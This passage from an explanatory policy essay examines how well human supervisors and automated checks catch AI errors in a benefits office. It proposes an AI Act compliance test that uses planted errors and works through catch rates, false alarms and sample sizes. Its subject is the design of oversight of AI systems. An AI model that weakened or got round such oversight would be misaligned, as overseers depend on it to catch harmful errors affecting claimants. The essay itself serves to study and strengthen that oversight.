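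| Staff decide everything without AI | They get 2% wrong, a fifth of those seriously | 200 | 40 |

Better support for supervisors needs to be tested in real workplaces by comparing the share of AI errors they catch with and without it. Hallsworth suggests limiting how many AI systems one person supervises, protecting time away from oversight, and having staff practise the work themselves. He also warns that overloaded supervisors and bored ones need nearly opposite remedies, so an employer has to find out which problem its supervisors have.

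Liu and Xu propose letting AI handle low-risk tasks alone, having people supervise medium-risk ones, and leaving the final decision to people when the risk is high. Saving people for high-stakes decisions depends on sending them the right cases. In the example, if only half of the serious errors reached staff, 12 would get through instead of four. An organisation would therefore need to check a random sample of the cases that staff never saw. It would also need to show that people who make decisions only occasionally keep their skills.

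The case for automated checks is strongest when software clearly beats people on the same cases, as it did in Anthropic's experiment. Collins would remove people from simple predictions entirely. But software that catches 85% of errors overall might still miss most of the serious ones, especially if it fails on the same cases as the AI it checks. Evaluations should therefore report serious errors separately and use real cases as well as planted ones. For high-risk systems in the EU, automated checks could only supplement people, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system.

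Green's position implies not using systems that nobody can supervise. Justifying this requires showing both that supervisors miss errors and that the alternative is better. In the example, abandoning the AI would result in 40 serious errors a month if staff get 2% of decisions wrong, but ten if they get 0.5% wrong. Refusing to use an AI is easier to justify when it would do something new, such as scanning faces in a crowd, because the alternative is often not doing it.

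### A requirement that regulators could test

All four policies require knowing how many errors supervisors catch. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* expects future compliance tests to range from checklists to experiments, but notes that experiments take considerable expertise and that nobody has settled how often to repeat an assessment. The standards that will spell out the AI Act's requirements could include a test. For the benefits office, it might read:

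During the last two hours of ordinary shifts, supervisors must stop at least 70% of planted serious errors and no more than 5% of sound decisions. No more than one case in 100 may be a planted error. An outside auditor selects the planted errors from the kinds of mistakes the system has made. The office repeats the test every year and after each major update.

The limit on planted errors matters most because a supervisor's ideal catch rate rises as errors become more common. If the AI's real error rate is 1%, the ideal catch rate for a supervisor with a sensitivity of 1.7 is 3%. Planting one more error per 100 cases raises it to about 8%, so even this test slightly overstates her usual catch rate. If one case in five contained an error, she should catch about 51%, and the office would learn little about her performance on an ordinary day.

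The limit on false alarms keeps supervisors from passing by refusing nearly everything, but it also makes the test hard to pass. With a sensitivity of 1.7, a supervisor who wrongly stops 5% of sound decisions catches only about 52% of errors. To catch 70%, she would have to stop about 12% of sound decisions, or nearly 1,200 a month across the office. So she couldn't pass just by stopping more decisions. She would need to get better at telling good decisions from bad ones, perhaps with more time or better information.

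Testing staff with planted errors at the end of ordinary shifts captures the effects of tiredness, boredom and the temptation to finish early. The software must remove each planted error before the decision takes effect, so that no real claimant loses money. Staff should know that planted errors exist, but not when they will appear.

The test is feasible for a team. Suppose 20 supervisors each review 25 cases in the last two hours of the day, and one case in 100 is a planted error. The team sees five planted errors a day, or 100 in four working weeks. If it catches at least 78, the auditor can be fairly sure that the team's true catch rate is above 70%, because a team at exactly 70% would do that well less than 5% of the time. A team with a true rate of 80% would still fail about a quarter of the time. With 200 planted errors, that team would pass more than nine times in ten.

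These figures are optimistic if a few supervisors are much worse than the rest, because they assume that all the planted errors are independent. The team average can also make such supervisors hard to spot. An average of 80% could mean that half the team caught every error and the other half caught 60%.

A regulator should base the minimum catch rate on how much harm it will accept. If the AI in another office makes 100 serious errors a month and the regulator will tolerate 30, supervisors must catch 70%. If a better AI makes only 30, the office meets the limit without supervisors. If the regulator will tolerate only one error in the original 100, supervisors must catch 99%, far more than the doctors and testers in earlier experiments caught. The office would then have to improve the AI, add other checks or decide those cases without AI.
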